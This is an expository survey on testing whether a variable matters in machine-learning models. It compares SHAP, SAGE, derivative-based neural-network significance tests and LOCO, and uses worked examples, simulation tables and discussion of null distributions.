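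They found the function with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the values of f. They required the SHAP values to be zero on the ring and maximized the difference in f between two points with the same x2. A difference is possible because interventional SHAP also evaluates f off the ring. It combines the x1 of one observation with the x2 of another, and many of these combinations never occur in the data. The values of f at such points affect the attributions but no real predictions.

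They also give examples on small grids, and one of that kind is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that (X1, X2) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and let

f(x) = x1 (1 − 4 x2²)

At all four points f(x) equals x1. At the observation (1, 0), adding X1 first moves the average prediction from 0 to 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, a contribution of −1, while adding it second moves the average from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. The average contribution is zero. The same happens at (−1, 0) with the signs reversed, and at the other two points every contribution of X1 is zero. So X1 has an attribution of zero at every data point, and the whole prediction is attributed to X2.

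The function g(x) = x1 makes the same predictions on these four points, but its interventional attributions are x1 for X1 and zero for X2. No amount of data would let us distinguish f from g, but the variable with zero attribution is X1 under f and X2 under g.

The zero arises because contributions of opposite sign cancel. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a Shapley value averages contributions that can be positive for some subsets and negative for others, so a zero average doesn't mean that every contribution is zero. They don't claim that cancellation is common in practice. Integrated gradients can also cancel along their path. For f(x) = x1² with baseline −1, the attribution at x1 = 1 is zero, because the derivative is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second.

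### The remedy and its price

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this problem by looking at more points. They define the extended support as all the combinations of values that could occur if each variable kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. In the four-point example, this adds the centre (0, 0) and the four corners, such as (1, 1). They prove that f does not depend on x_j anywhere on the extended support if and only if the interventional SHAP value of x_j is zero everywhere on it.

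The proof splits the attribution into two averages, φ_j = A f − B f, where A f covers the subsets that include j and B f covers those that do not. B f never depends on x_j, so if φ_j is zero everywhere, A f equals B f and cannot depend on x_j either. The rest of the proof shows that one can recover f from A f without reintroducing x_j. This is plausible because f itself is one of the terms in A f, but it is harder to prove when the variables are dependent, because the order of averaging then matters. Knowing A f only on the data is not enough to recover f, so the proof does not rule out the ring example.

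So contributions can cancel at particular points, even at all the points in the data, but not across the whole extended support. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation for Shapley values based on interventions, but this theorem gives one for interventional SHAP as defined here. If the data fill the space, as the normal variables of the running example do, zero attribution on all the data is enough to rule out cancellation.

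In practice, estimated attributions are never exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If f takes values between 0 and 1 and the mean absolute SHAP value of x_j, computed and averaged over the extended distribution, is at most ε, then some function that ignores x_j differs from f by less than p²ε in mean squared error over that distribution. They prove a similar bound, with an extra error term, for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation algorithm. Shuffling each column of the data separately gives a sample from the extended distribution, and the SHAP software can then be run on the shuffled table. In the four-point example, this gives X1 a mean absolute attribution of 0.5, because its attribution is −2 or 2 at the corners.

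The approximate bound is loose. The constant ½ is always within ¼ of such an f in mean squared error, so the bound is informative only when p²ε is below ¼. That requires a mean attribution under 0.0025 with 10 variables and under 0.000025 with 100. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so it may not hold for real observations that lie where shuffled rows are rare.

The theorem's second drawback is that it concerns the formula of f at points where nobody will ever use it. Ewald and colleagues' model f(x) = x1 − x2 always predicts 0 because the two variables are identical, yet the interventional attributions are x1 and −x2. A biologist could discard either variable after a small change to the formula, but the attributions are large because f would vary if x1 and x2 differed. In the running example the correlation is only 0.9, and still about a third of shuffled rows have a wider gap between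 x1 and x2 than 99.7% of real rows. A fitted forest's predictions for those shuffled rows are mostly extrapolation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating variables; they aimed to give a common practice a sound basis.

### Credit for a variable that the model ignores

Conditional SHAP uses only combinations of values that can occur, so the four-point trick does not work on it. There it gives x1 for X1 and zero for X2, as it should. But it fails in the other direction. In the running example, with f(x) = x1², the value function is

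v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = x1², v({2}) = 0.81 x2² + 0.19, v({1,2}) = x1²

The third term is the average of X1² among observations with X2 = x2. The attribution of X2 is then

φ_2 = ½ (0.81 x2² + 0.19 − 1) + ½ (x1² − x1²) = 0.405 (x2² − 1)

At x2 = 2, the attribution to X2 is about 1.2, although x2 does not appear in the formula and adds nothing once X1 is known. This attribution comes from the orderings in which X2 is added first and acts as a proxy for X1.

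A variable that does not appear in f can still have a nonzero conditional SHAP value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain that this is consistent with the property that a player who adds nothing gets zero, because the property concerns the value function v, and a variable can change v without appearing in f. They fitted a lasso to ten variables measured on diabetes patients, and seven variables had zero coefficients but nonzero conditional SHAP values. They also note that when every value of a continuous variable is unique, conditioning on one variable in the training data leaves only the observation itself, so all the variables get equal attributions. Smoothing over nearby observations avoids this, but the result then depends on the amount of smoothing.

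Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. In their example, f(x) = x1 and X2 is a copy of X1, a fair coin flip. Conditional SHAP gives the unused X2 half the attribution. They argue that an algorithm's inputs are causes of its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. An input's effect is therefore what happens to the output when someone sets that input, which does not change the others. On this view, estimating the conditional distribution more accurately would make SHAP worse.

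The case for the conditional version depends on the purpose of the analysis. Covert and colleagues note that the interventional approach can assign zero importance to a sensitive attribute such as race even if the model relies on correlated variables such as zip code. An auditor may want a nonzero attribution in that case, and so may prefer the conditional version.

### Shapley shares of accuracy

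The shares of explained variance in the running example follow the same pattern. X1 alone explains 2 of the 3 units of variance in Y, X2 alone explains 1.31, and the two together explain 2. So

φ_1 = ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 − 1.31) ≈ 1.34

φ_2 = ½ × 1.31 + ½ × (2 − 2) ≈ 0.66

These are population values for the best possible predictor, so more data or a better model will not shrink the 0.66. That is almost as large as the 0.69 increase in error when X1 is removed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the effect in fitted models, using gradient boosting on 10,000 observations to estimate SAGE values for two normal variables with correlation 0.6 and an outcome that depends linearly on only one of them. Over 100 repetitions, the irrelevant variable had clearly nonzero importance. According to the formula, its share should be 18% of the explained variance.

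Variables in a chain can also get credit when they are irrelevant given the others. Raskutti and colleagues consider X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, where each step adds independent noise. X1 and X2 don't help predict Y once X3 is known, but if X1 and all the noise terms have variance 1, the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 11% for X1, 28% for X2 and 61% for X3. In their simulations with two such chains, SAGE did worse than every other method they tried, even though they gave it the true regression function.

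Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose, as a minimal axiom, that any importance measure should be zero if and only if X_j and Y are conditionally independent given the other variables. SAGE violates this axiom. Covert and colleagues share credit among variables because removing variables one at a time makes exact copies look unimportant, and judging each variable alone makes the exclusive-or pair look unimportant. Averaging over all subsets gives credit in both cases. This is a sensible way to describe where a model's accuracy comes from, but it works poorly for choosing a minimal set of variables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the step from a global Shapley score to a selection rule as a separate modelling decision, which the Shapley axioms do not justify by themselves.

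The algorithm Covert and colleagues ran in their experiments draws values for the missing variables from their overall distribution, as interventional SHAP does. In the running example, this version of SAGE gives 2 for X1 and 0 for X2. Its values no longer measure explained variance, because a model with randomly filled gaps is no longer the best predictor, so contributions can be negative and cancel. For f(x) = x1 − x2 with identical copies and an unrelated Y of variance 1, the first copy to join lowers accuracy by 1 and the second restores it, so both shares are zero.

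### Which null each zero matches

If the null hypothesis implies a zero attribution, a test can treat a clearly nonzero estimate as evidence against the null. Otherwise, the test will reject true null hypotheses, and more often as the sample grows. Conversely, if a zero attribution implies the null hypothesis, every departure from the null gives a nonzero attribution. Otherwise, the test has no power against some alternatives.

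Conditional SHAP has the second guarantee. Multiplying φ_j(X) by the prediction f(X) and averaging over the population gives a weighted sum, over all subsets S of the other variables, of the extra variance of f(X) that X_j explains once X_S is known. No term in this sum can be negative, so if φ_j is zero at every observation, every term is zero. This includes the term where S contains all the other variables, so f is a function of X_-j on the data. In the running example, the average for X2 is 0.66, its Shapley share.

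The same reasoning applies to SAGE for the best predictor. Covert and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, the SAGE value of X_j is a weighted average of the information that X_j adds to each subset of the other variables, which is never negative. A zero therefore implies conditional independence, and also that X_j adds nothing to any smaller subset. Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that a zero requires X_j to be independent of the outcome and of all the other variables. That is slightly too strong, since a variable correlated only with other irrelevant variables also gets zero.

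| Attribution | Null hypothesis | Null implies zero | Zero implies null | X2 in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, on the data | functional null for f | yes | no | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP, on the extended support | functional null for f on that support | yes | yes | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one baseline | functional null for f | yes | no | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, on the data | f ignores x_j on the data | no | yes | 0.405 (x2² − 1) |
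| SAGE, best predictor, squared error | conditional mean independence | no | yes | 0.66 |
| SAGE, best predictor, cross-entropy | conditional independence | no | yes | nonzero |

For testing conditional independence, this rules out conditional SHAP and SAGE as they stand, though MinShap is meant to fix the problem by replacing the average over subsets with a minimum. Interventional SHAP remains a candidate when the functional null for the true regression function matches conditional independence, as it does when the noise is independent of the variables. But the analyst has only a fitted model, not the true function. A forest trained on the running example will sometimes split on X2, so its interventional attributions for X2 will be small but not zero. Deciding whether they are small enough requires a null distribution, which attributions don't provide.

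## Tests on the derivatives of a fitted model

For one measure of a variable's effect, statisticians have worked out a null distribution that applies to a fitted neural network. The measure is the slope, the derivative of the regression function f with respect to x_j. In a linear model it is β_j everywhere, but when f curves it changes from point to point, so the analyst averages its square over the population:

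λ_j = E[(∂f(X)/∂x_j)²]

The null hypothesis is λ_j = 0. In a linear model λ_j equals β_j². In the running example the derivative of x1² is 2 x1, so λ_1 = 4 E[X1²] = 4, while λ_2 = 0 because x2 does not appear in the function.

Squaring the slopes prevents those of opposite sign from cancelling. Without it, the average slope for X1 would be zero, like the slope of the best line, and the test would miss X1 as the t-test does. Horel and Giesecke add that squaring keeps the measure differentiable, whereas the absolute value is not differentiable at zero, and that it separates large slopes from small ones.

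A zero λ_j is equivalent to the functional null for the true regression function only if the values of X_j have no gaps. Suppose X_j never falls between −1 and 1, and the expected outcome is 0 when X_j is below −1 and 1 when it is above 1. The derivative is then zero at every observation, even though the expected outcome depends on X_j. Binary variables and forests have the same problem.

The size of λ_j is also a poor measure of how much accuracy depends on the variable. Changing the unit of a length from metres to centimetres divides λ_j by 10,000. The function 0.1 sin(20x) has an average squared derivative of about 2 but a variance of only about 0.005. In the running example, λ_1 is 4 whatever the correlation between X1 and X2, whereas the loss of accuracy from dropping X1 shrinks as X2 becomes a better substitute.

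### Simulating the null distribution

An estimate of λ_j is never negative, and noise in the fitted function makes it positive even for an irrelevant variable, so the analyst has to know how large the estimate tends to be when the true λ_j is zero.

Racine (1997), in *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression*, estimated f by kernel regression, which predicts the outcome at a point as a weighted average of nearby observed outcomes. The bandwidth determines how near an observation must be to count. Earlier tests took their null distribution from large-sample theory, in which the bandwidth shrinks to zero. But the statistic depends heavily on the bandwidth, so two reasonable bandwidths could lead to opposite conclusions.

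Racine instead uses a bootstrap to simulate data sets in which the null hypothesis is true. He fits the regression and computes its predictions with X_j held at its mean, so that they don't vary with X_j. He adds residuals drawn at random with replacement to these predictions to create artificial outcomes, refits the regression to them, and computes the statistic. He repeats this 1,000 times, and the test rejects if the statistic from the real data exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

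The test performed badly in this simple form. With 50 observations, an outcome that followed a sine curve in X1, and an irrelevant X2, it rejected the null hypothesis for X2 in 9% to 34% of samples at a nominal 5% level, depending on the bandwidth. Racine fixed this by dividing each derivative by its standard error, and the whole statistic by a standard error from a second bootstrap of 100 resamples nested inside the first. The rejection rate then stayed between 5% and 7%. The correction requires about 100,000 extra fits for each variable, and he had no proof that the bootstrap was valid for this statistic.

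He applied the test to weekly dollar exchange rates for six countries, and for all six it rejected the hypothesis that last week's change carries no information about this week's. But resampling residuals this way assumes the noise is the same everywhere, and exchange rates have calm and turbulent periods, so the p-values may be unreliable. His one-week forecasts are better evidence, since their errors were 3% to 6% smaller than those of a random walk.

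White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, proposed bootstrap tests for the inputs of a neural network and reported reasonable level and power in a small simulation. Palma and Sartoris (2016), in *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, set out the theory. The statistic is again the average squared derivative. The limit distribution of n times the statistic has not been tabulated, so the test uses the bootstrap. Palma and Sartoris applied it to 179 months of the Brazilian exchange rate and concluded that past rates help to predict the next one. Their preferred network had only two hidden units (the intermediate functions that a network adds up). If the true function is too complicated for two units, the test concerns the best small network and not the true function. The t-test has the same problem in a more severe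 form.

One could also test a network's weights directly. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) applies a Wald test, a joint version of the t-test, to all the weights that leave an input. Its results for one data set, which included age, body mass index and smoking, broadly agreed with those of a linear regression. But a network's weights are not unique, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction. Derivatives avoid this problem because they depend only on the predictions.

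### A network that grows with the sample

Horel and Giesecke derived the large-sample distribution of their test statistic to avoid the bootstrap, which is slow when each fit requires training a network. Their network has one hidden layer of K S-shaped units, and K grows with the number of observations n. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so in the limit the test concerns f itself. K must grow slowly enough that K^(2+1/d) log K stays within a constant multiple of n, where d is the number of variables.

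The error of the fitted function f_n shrinks like 1/r_n, with

r_n = (n / log n)^((d+1)/(2(2d+1)))

In linear regression the corresponding rate is √n. With eight variables the exponent here is about 0.26, so, ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about 14 times as much data, compared with 4 times as much in linear regression. At 100,000 observations r_n is about 11 and √n is about 316.

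Horel and Giesecke then prove that the scaled error r_n (f_n − f) converges to a random function h*, which is roughly the smooth function that correlates most with the noise in the sample.

To get from the function to the statistic, write f_n as f + h/r_n and expand the square:

E[(∂f_n/∂x_j)²] = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²] + (2/r_n) E[(∂f/∂x_j)(∂h/∂x_j)] + (1/r_n²) E[(∂h/∂x_j)²]

Usually the middle term determines how the estimate varies between samples, and a first-order approximation suffices. Under the null hypothesis ∂f/∂x_j is zero everywhere, so only the last term is left. The statistic must therefore be multiplied by r_n², and its limit is the average squared derivative of h*. Similarly, when a regression coefficient β_j is zero, n times its squared estimate b_j² has a chi-squared limit, up to a constant.

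Here the limit is more complicated. Horel and Giesecke write h* as a sum of basis functions, such as sine and cosine waves, with random coefficients. The limit becomes

B² × [Σ_i (α_i² / d_i⁴) χ_i²] / [Σ_i χ_i² / d_i²]

Each χ_i² is an independent chi-squared variable, α_i is the factor by which differentiation with respect to x_j multiplies wave i, and d_i is a penalty that grows with the wave's roughness. The paper calls this a mixture of chi-squares. An analyst can truncate the sums, draw the χ_i² many times and take the 95th percentile of the results.

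The constant B, which bounds the overall size of f and its derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounding d/2 down), and so limits how rough f can be, remains unknown. If B is set too small, the threshold is too low and the test rejects true null hypotheses too often. If it is set too large, the test loses power. Horel and Giesecke estimate B by adding a few noise variables to the data before training. The null hypothesis is true for these variables by construction, so comparing their statistics with the limit computed at B = 1 gives the scale. Because there are only a few noise variables, they use the largest statistic rather than the average, to be conservative.

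Some doubts remain about the theory. The convergence theorem assumes that the fitted network nearly maximises the purely random part of the training criterion. Training maximises the whole criterion, which includes a penalty for departing from f, and nobody can check the assumption without knowing f. The noise variance also cancels out of the limit, which is odd because noisier data produce larger spurious coefficients in linear regression, and one would expect the same of spurious derivatives. The added noise variables may correct for this in practice, since their statistics reflect the noise in the data.

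However, the noise variables are independent of the real variables, which causes another problem. In a linear version of the running example, the estimated slope of X2 has about 5.3 (1/0.19) times the variance of the estimated slope of an independent noise variable. A threshold that is exactly right for the noise variable would reject for X2 about 39% of the time.

### Two error rates for one limit

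Horel and Giesecke simulated eight independent variables, uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5 X6) + 0.1 X7 + ε

where ε has a standard deviation of 0.01 and X8 plays no part. They trained on 100,000 observations, and a network with 25 hidden units predicted best. To measure rejection rates they repeated the test on 250 simulated data sets at the 5% level.

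They computed the null distribution in two ways. The series method uses the formula above with truncated sums. The discretisation method replaces the infinite set of smooth functions with 500 networks that have random weights. For each network, it draws a number from a normal distribution whose variance is the network's mean squared output. The network with the largest number stands in for h*, and its average squared derivative is one draw from the null distribution. They repeated this 10,000 times.

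| Variable | Average squared derivative | Rejection rate, series | Rejection rate, discretisation | Rejection rate, linear t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.31 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X2 | 0.332 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X3 | 0.331 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| X4 | 0.267 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| X5 | 0.480 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| X6 | 0.479 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| X7 | 0.0101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X8 | 0.0000042 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.04 |

The estimates are close to the true values, which are 4/3 for X1 and 0.01 for X7. The test has power 1 for all seven relevant variables, which compares well with the t-test, but this is little evidence that the null distribution is correct. The statistic of X7, the weakest relevant variable, is about 2,400 times that of X8, so a threshold could be wrong by a factor of several hundred and still separate them. The noise is tiny and the sample is large, which makes this example easier than most real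 data sets.

The false rejection rates are more informative. A test with a false rejection rate of exactly 5% would reject for X8 in 12 or 13 of the 250 data sets. The series method did so in about 88, which makes it invalid here. Horel and Giesecke suspect that their approximate distribution understates the variance of the statistic in finite samples. The discretisation method never rejected for X8, and they describe its power and size (the false rejection rate) as perfect. A valid test can have a size of zero, but if the true size were 5%, the chance of no rejections in 250 data sets would be about 3 in a million, so the threshold is too high. Weaker effects would probably have shown a loss of power.

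Both methods are meant to approximate the same limit, so at least one of them approximates it badly. We can't tell from the simulation whether the limit itself is accurate at 100,000 observations.

In a second simulation some of the variables were correlated, and the discretisation method rejected the null hypothesis for X8 in 0.4% of data sets. Horel and Giesecke take this as a sign of robustness, but the correlations were all between relevant variables, and X8 was still independent of everything else. The simulation did not include the harder case of an irrelevant variable that is correlated with a relevant one, such as X2 in the running example.

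They also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017, with the logarithm of the price as the outcome and 68 explanatory variables scaled to unit variance. The test rejected the null hypothesis for 64 of the 68 variables at the 5% level. The previous sale price had the largest statistic (1.64), followed by land area (1.62) and the month of the sale (1.34). Floor area came tenth, at 0.06. The four variables without a significant effect all describe price changes in foreclosure sales.

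The 64 rejections are hard to interpret. The variables include average mortgage rates for five regions of the United States, which presumably move closely together. Nearly identical variables can have large and opposite slopes that cancel in the predictions, as in the model x1 − x2, and both would then have large test statistics. The theory assumes that every combination of values can occur, which rules out exact copies. It also assumes that derivatives up to order 36 exist when there are 68 variables, which nobody could verify for house prices.

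### Deeper networks

Horel and Giesecke's proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, partly because the convergence rate they borrow was derived for such networks. Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2024), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extend it to networks with any fixed number of layers. They derive a new convergence rate and use the discretisation method for the null distribution. Their result requires weights within a fixed bound and smooth units, which excludes the popular ReLU unit (zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones).

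Fallahgoul and colleagues simulate data that resemble stock returns, with weak signals, correlated variables and noise that depends on some of the variables. Their theory does not allow this kind of noise. Only three of the 100 or 200 variables matter. At the 5% level, the test found the relevant variables in 69% to 82% of repetitions and flagged irrelevant ones in 12% to 20%. Fallahgoul and colleagues regard this as good performance, and the test does rank the variables well, but it flags irrelevant variables too often to be a valid 5% test in this setting.

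The p-values of the irrelevant variables suggest that the null distribution has the wrong shape. If it were accurate, each p-value would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.5. For most of these variables, the median was 1.000 after rounding. The threshold seems far too high for them and too low for some other irrelevant variables, so no single rescaling would fix the test.

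In data on US stocks from 1967 to 2019, only a few of 78 company characteristics were significant at the 1% level in all five trained networks. The previous month's return was the most influential. None of eight macroeconomic variables was significant, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter, because each has only one value a month for all stocks and the training data covered only 240 months.

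*Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests* (Fallahgoul, 2025) removes the bound on the weights and allows a wider class of units. Its proof replaces metric entropy, which counts how many functions it takes to cover a class, with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. This lowers the smoothness requirement to more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of variables. With eight variables, the test requires five derivatives instead of the six in the earlier theory. The requirement still grows with d, so it remains demanding when there are many variables.

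### Evidence from a Bayesian network

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, test the derivative without using a limit distribution. They train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. They draw weights from this distribution many times, compute the derivative for each draw, and estimate the density of the resulting derivatives. The evidence for the null hypothesis that the derivative is zero is the share of draws at which this density is no higher than it is at zero. The evidence is 1 if the density is highest at zero and close to 0 if zero lies far out in the tail.

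The derivative can be taken at a single observation, so the method can find that a variable matters for some people and not for others. For example, max(0, x) has slope 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. But a variable with zero slope at one point can still affect the outcome when it changes by a larger amount. In a simulation with a cos(x) term, the evidence for the null was concentrated near 1 around x = 0, where the curve is flat.

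To test a variable across the whole population, Liu and colleagues take the median of the evidence across observations. They reused Horel and Giesecke's formula but raised the noise standard deviation from 0.01 to 1. The median evidence was about 0.64 for the irrelevant variable and between 0.20 and 0.28 for the weak linear one, depending on the version of the method. A cutoff of 0.05 would miss the weak variable, which the ordinary t-test detected with a p-value below 0.001.

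Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 variables, of which 50 mattered. With 10,000 observations, the method separated the two groups perfectly. With 1,000, the version based on derivatives found 84% of the relevant variables, and 82% of the variables it flagged were relevant, which implies about 9 false findings among the 50 irrelevant ones. The t-test found 54% of the relevant variables, with fewer false findings. They prove that, under certain conditions, the evidence for an irrelevant variable converges to 1 as the sample grows. This does not guarantee that a cutoff of 0.05 gives a false rejection rate of 5%, and in the smaller sample the rate was about 18%.

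### Keeping the null and changing the statistic

Several other tests of the same null hypothesis obtain the null distribution differently. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) compares the fit of networks with and without the restriction that the derivatives are zero. For one hidden layer, the statistic has an ordinary chi-squared limit, so the analyst does not need to estimate B. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) returns to resampling, on the grounds that the limit distribution of the derivative is hard to derive. It also tests for nonlinearity by checking whether the derivative is constant, as it is for a linear effect.

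*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep networks that first reduce the inputs to a few weighted sums. It tests whether the outcome depends on particular sums, without using derivatives. Splitting the data into two parts of similar size gives a statistic with a standard normal limit and a variance that the analyst can estimate. However, the test applies to a weighted sum, and a single variable may contribute to several of them. Giesecke and his co-authors have also moved away from derivatives, and their *AICO* (2025) tests whether masking a variable makes a model's predictions less accurate.

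## Tests on the loss of accuracy when a variable is removed

A derivative measures how steeply predictions change with a variable, but an analyst may care more about how much worse the predictions would be without it. LOCO (leave one covariate out), which Jing Lei and co-authors introduced in 2018, measures this by retraining the model without the variable.

### The estimate and its target

The analyst trains one model m̂ on all the variables and another model m̂_-j, of the same kind, on all of them except X_j. On n test observations that neither model has seen, the LOCO estimate, in the form given in *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), is

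ψ̂_j = (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ(m̂_-j(x_i without x_ij), y_i) − ℓ(m̂(x_i), y_i)]

where ℓ is the loss. Suppose the loss is squared error and both models approach the best possible predictors as the data grow. The estimate then approaches

ψ_j = E[(Y − E[Y | X_-j])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | X])²]

This is the τ of Lundborg and colleagues, so the null hypothesis ψ_j = 0 is conditional mean independence.

In the running example, ψ_1 is 2(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 0.69, because X1² has a variance of 2 and X2 can explain a share 0.9⁴ of that variance, while ψ_2 is 0.

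Retraining lets the remaining variables stand in for the missing one. If the correlation between X1 and X2 were 0.99, ψ_1 would be only 0.08. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) call this correlation bias in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*. They propose instead estimating the value that ψ_j would have if X_j were independent of the other variables and the regression function stayed the same. For X1 this value is 2 at any correlation below 1. But estimating it requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur, and they found that the confidence intervals were wide. The original LOCO target is the right one for deciding whether an analyst can do without a variable, because a variable with a near-copy is dispensable.

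LOCO takes a lot of computation because it requires fitting an extra model for every variable. The larger simulation designs in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had 50 variables, 30 of them irrelevant, and for the smaller samples the researchers refitted the model for only ten of those 30.

### Two trained models or the population

The analyst can't fairly compare the errors with and without the variable on the training data, because a flexible model fits some of the noise. In least squares, adding a variable never raises the training error, even if the variable is a column of random numbers. Sample splitting avoids this problem by training on one part of the data and measuring the errors on the rest.

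A single split leaves less data for training the models and for measuring their errors. Cross-fitting recovers most of this loss. The analyst divides the data into, say, five folds, trains both models on four of them, measures the errors on the fifth, and repeats this for every fold. The estimate is the average over the folds. Williamson and colleagues recommend this for machine learning models. Without held-out data, their theory holds only if the complexity of the learning algorithm stays below a limit, which a forest or a network can easily exceed.

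Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of how much the errors of the two trained models differ. For squared error the expected difference is

ψ_j + E[(m̂_-j − m_-j)²] − E[(m̂ − m)²]

where m and m_-j are the best possible predictors with and without X_j. The last two terms are the estimation errors of the trained models.

The null hypothesis of the original LOCO test is that the trained model without X_j predicts no worse than the trained model with it. Suppose X2 does not improve prediction in the population, but an unlucky random start leaves the network without X2 badly trained. With a large test set, the LOCO test will reject the null hypothesis for X2. The rejection is correct for these two networks, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that X2 improves prediction in the population.

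Williamson and colleagues test ψ_j itself, so they need the estimation errors to be negligible compared with the sampling noise, which is of order 1/√n for an average of n losses. Since the estimation errors enter as squares, each predictor's typical error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). According to Verdinelli and Wasserman, the best estimators achieve this when the regression function of d variables has more than d/2 derivatives. Fallahgoul's test on derivatives requires the same smoothness.

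### Why the normal approximation fails

When X_j matters, ψ̂_j is approximately normal in large samples and the analyst can compute an ordinary confidence interval. Under the null hypothesis this breaks down, as a linear model shows. Let

Y = β X + ε

with X and ε independent and standard normal. The full model predicts b x, where b is the slope estimated from n training observations, and the reduced model predicts 0. On a test observation the loss difference is

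y² − (y − b x)² = 2 b x y − b² x² = (2bβ − b²) x² + 2 b x ε

If β is not zero, b is close to β, so the difference is roughly β² x² + 2β x ε. Its average over n test observations is close to β², with normal noise of order 1/√n.

If β is zero, only 2 b x ε − b² x² is left. The slope b is now pure noise, equal to Z′/√n with Z′ approximately standard normal. The test average of x ε is Z/√n, with Z another standard normal variable independent of Z′. The LOCO estimate is therefore about

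(2 Z Z′ − Z′²) / n

When the removed variable is irrelevant, the estimated loss of accuracy shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n and is not normally distributed. Its mean is negative because the full model has to estimate one extra slope whose true value is zero.

Dividing by the standard error doesn't help. The loss differences have a standard deviation of about 2|b|, so the t statistic becomes Z − |Z′|/2, which exceeds the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 in only about 2.5% of samples. Cross-fitting with very many folds lowers this rate further. Each model then trains on almost all the data, and the t statistic is about |Z|/2 − 1/|Z|, with Z now computed from the whole sample. It exceeds 1.645 in about one sample in 7,000.

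The same happens in any model. Large-sample theory approximates the error of an estimate by an average of one term per observation, the influence function. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives it for LOCO as

2 (Y − m)(m − m_-j) + (m − m_-j)² − ψ_j

Under the null hypothesis, m and m_-j are the same function and ψ_j is zero, so every term is also zero. Statisticians call this a degenerate null distribution. In a linear model, the analyst can multiply the estimate by n and work out the distribution of the remainder, much as the F-test does. Williamson and colleagues explain that this fails for flexible models because the remainder is the difference between two estimation errors, which generally shrinks more slowly than 1/n and depends on the algorithm. The false rejection rate can then fall to zero or rise above the intended level.

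Verdinelli and Wasserman note that when a variable matters only slightly, the estimate of its importance is neither normal nor chi-squared, and the estimate's spread can shrink at any rate between 1/n and 1/√n. They knew of no confidence interval that has the right coverage throughout this range and whose width still shrinks at the rate 1/n when the variable doesn't matter at all.

### What the repairs cost

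Williamson and colleagues estimate the error of the model with X_j and the error of the model without it on separate data. With six folds, for example, three give the first error and three give the second. Under the null hypothesis the two estimates have the same expected value but come from different observations, so their noise no longer cancels. Their difference is approximately normal, with a variance that the analyst can estimate. For R² this works unless none of the variables predicts the outcome.

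Computing the two errors on separate test data restores validity by putting back the noise that the comparison on the same observations had removed. In the running example, with perfectly trained models, detecting X1 with 80% power would take about 290 test observations with separate data, compared with about 90 if both errors came from the same observations.

The gap in sample size between the t-test and the test on separate data is far larger for weak variables. Let Y = 0.1 X1 + X2 + ε, where X1, X2 and ε are independent and standard normal, so that ψ_1 is 0.01. For 80% power, the t-test needs about 800 observations, and the test on separate data needs about 500,000, even with perfectly trained models. Halving ψ doubles the sample needed for the t-test but quadruples it for the test on separate data, because the noise in the two averages does not shrink with ψ.

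Verdinelli and Wasserman keep all the data together and widen the standard error from se to

√(se² + c²/n)

where c is a constant that they set from the variance of Y. Since the estimate itself is of order 1/n under the null hypothesis, it almost never exceeds a threshold of order 1/√n. The false rejection rate goes to zero, so the test is valid but doesn't use its 5%. With c equal to the variance of Y, detecting X1 in the last example takes about 120,000 observations.

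Dai and colleagues offer two tests. One uses separate data, and the other adds random noise of order 1/√n to the estimate. They choose the amount of noise by permuting the data many times. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that separate data, added noise and a wider standard error are basically the same correction, since each widens the interval by an amount of order 1/√n.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, reduce the cost by letting the two test sets overlap. They divide each test fold into two equal groups that share a fraction w of their members. One group gives the error with X_j and the other the error without it. At w = 0 this is the test on separate data, and at w = 1 it is the degenerate comparison on the same data. For any fixed w below 1,

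T = √(n / (2 − w)) × ψ̂_j / √((1 − w)(σ² + σ_-j²))

is standard normal in large samples under the null hypothesis, where σ² and σ_-j² are the variances of the two losses. The losses on shared observations cancel, which leaves a comparison between two separate groups of (1 − w)n/(2 − w) observations each.

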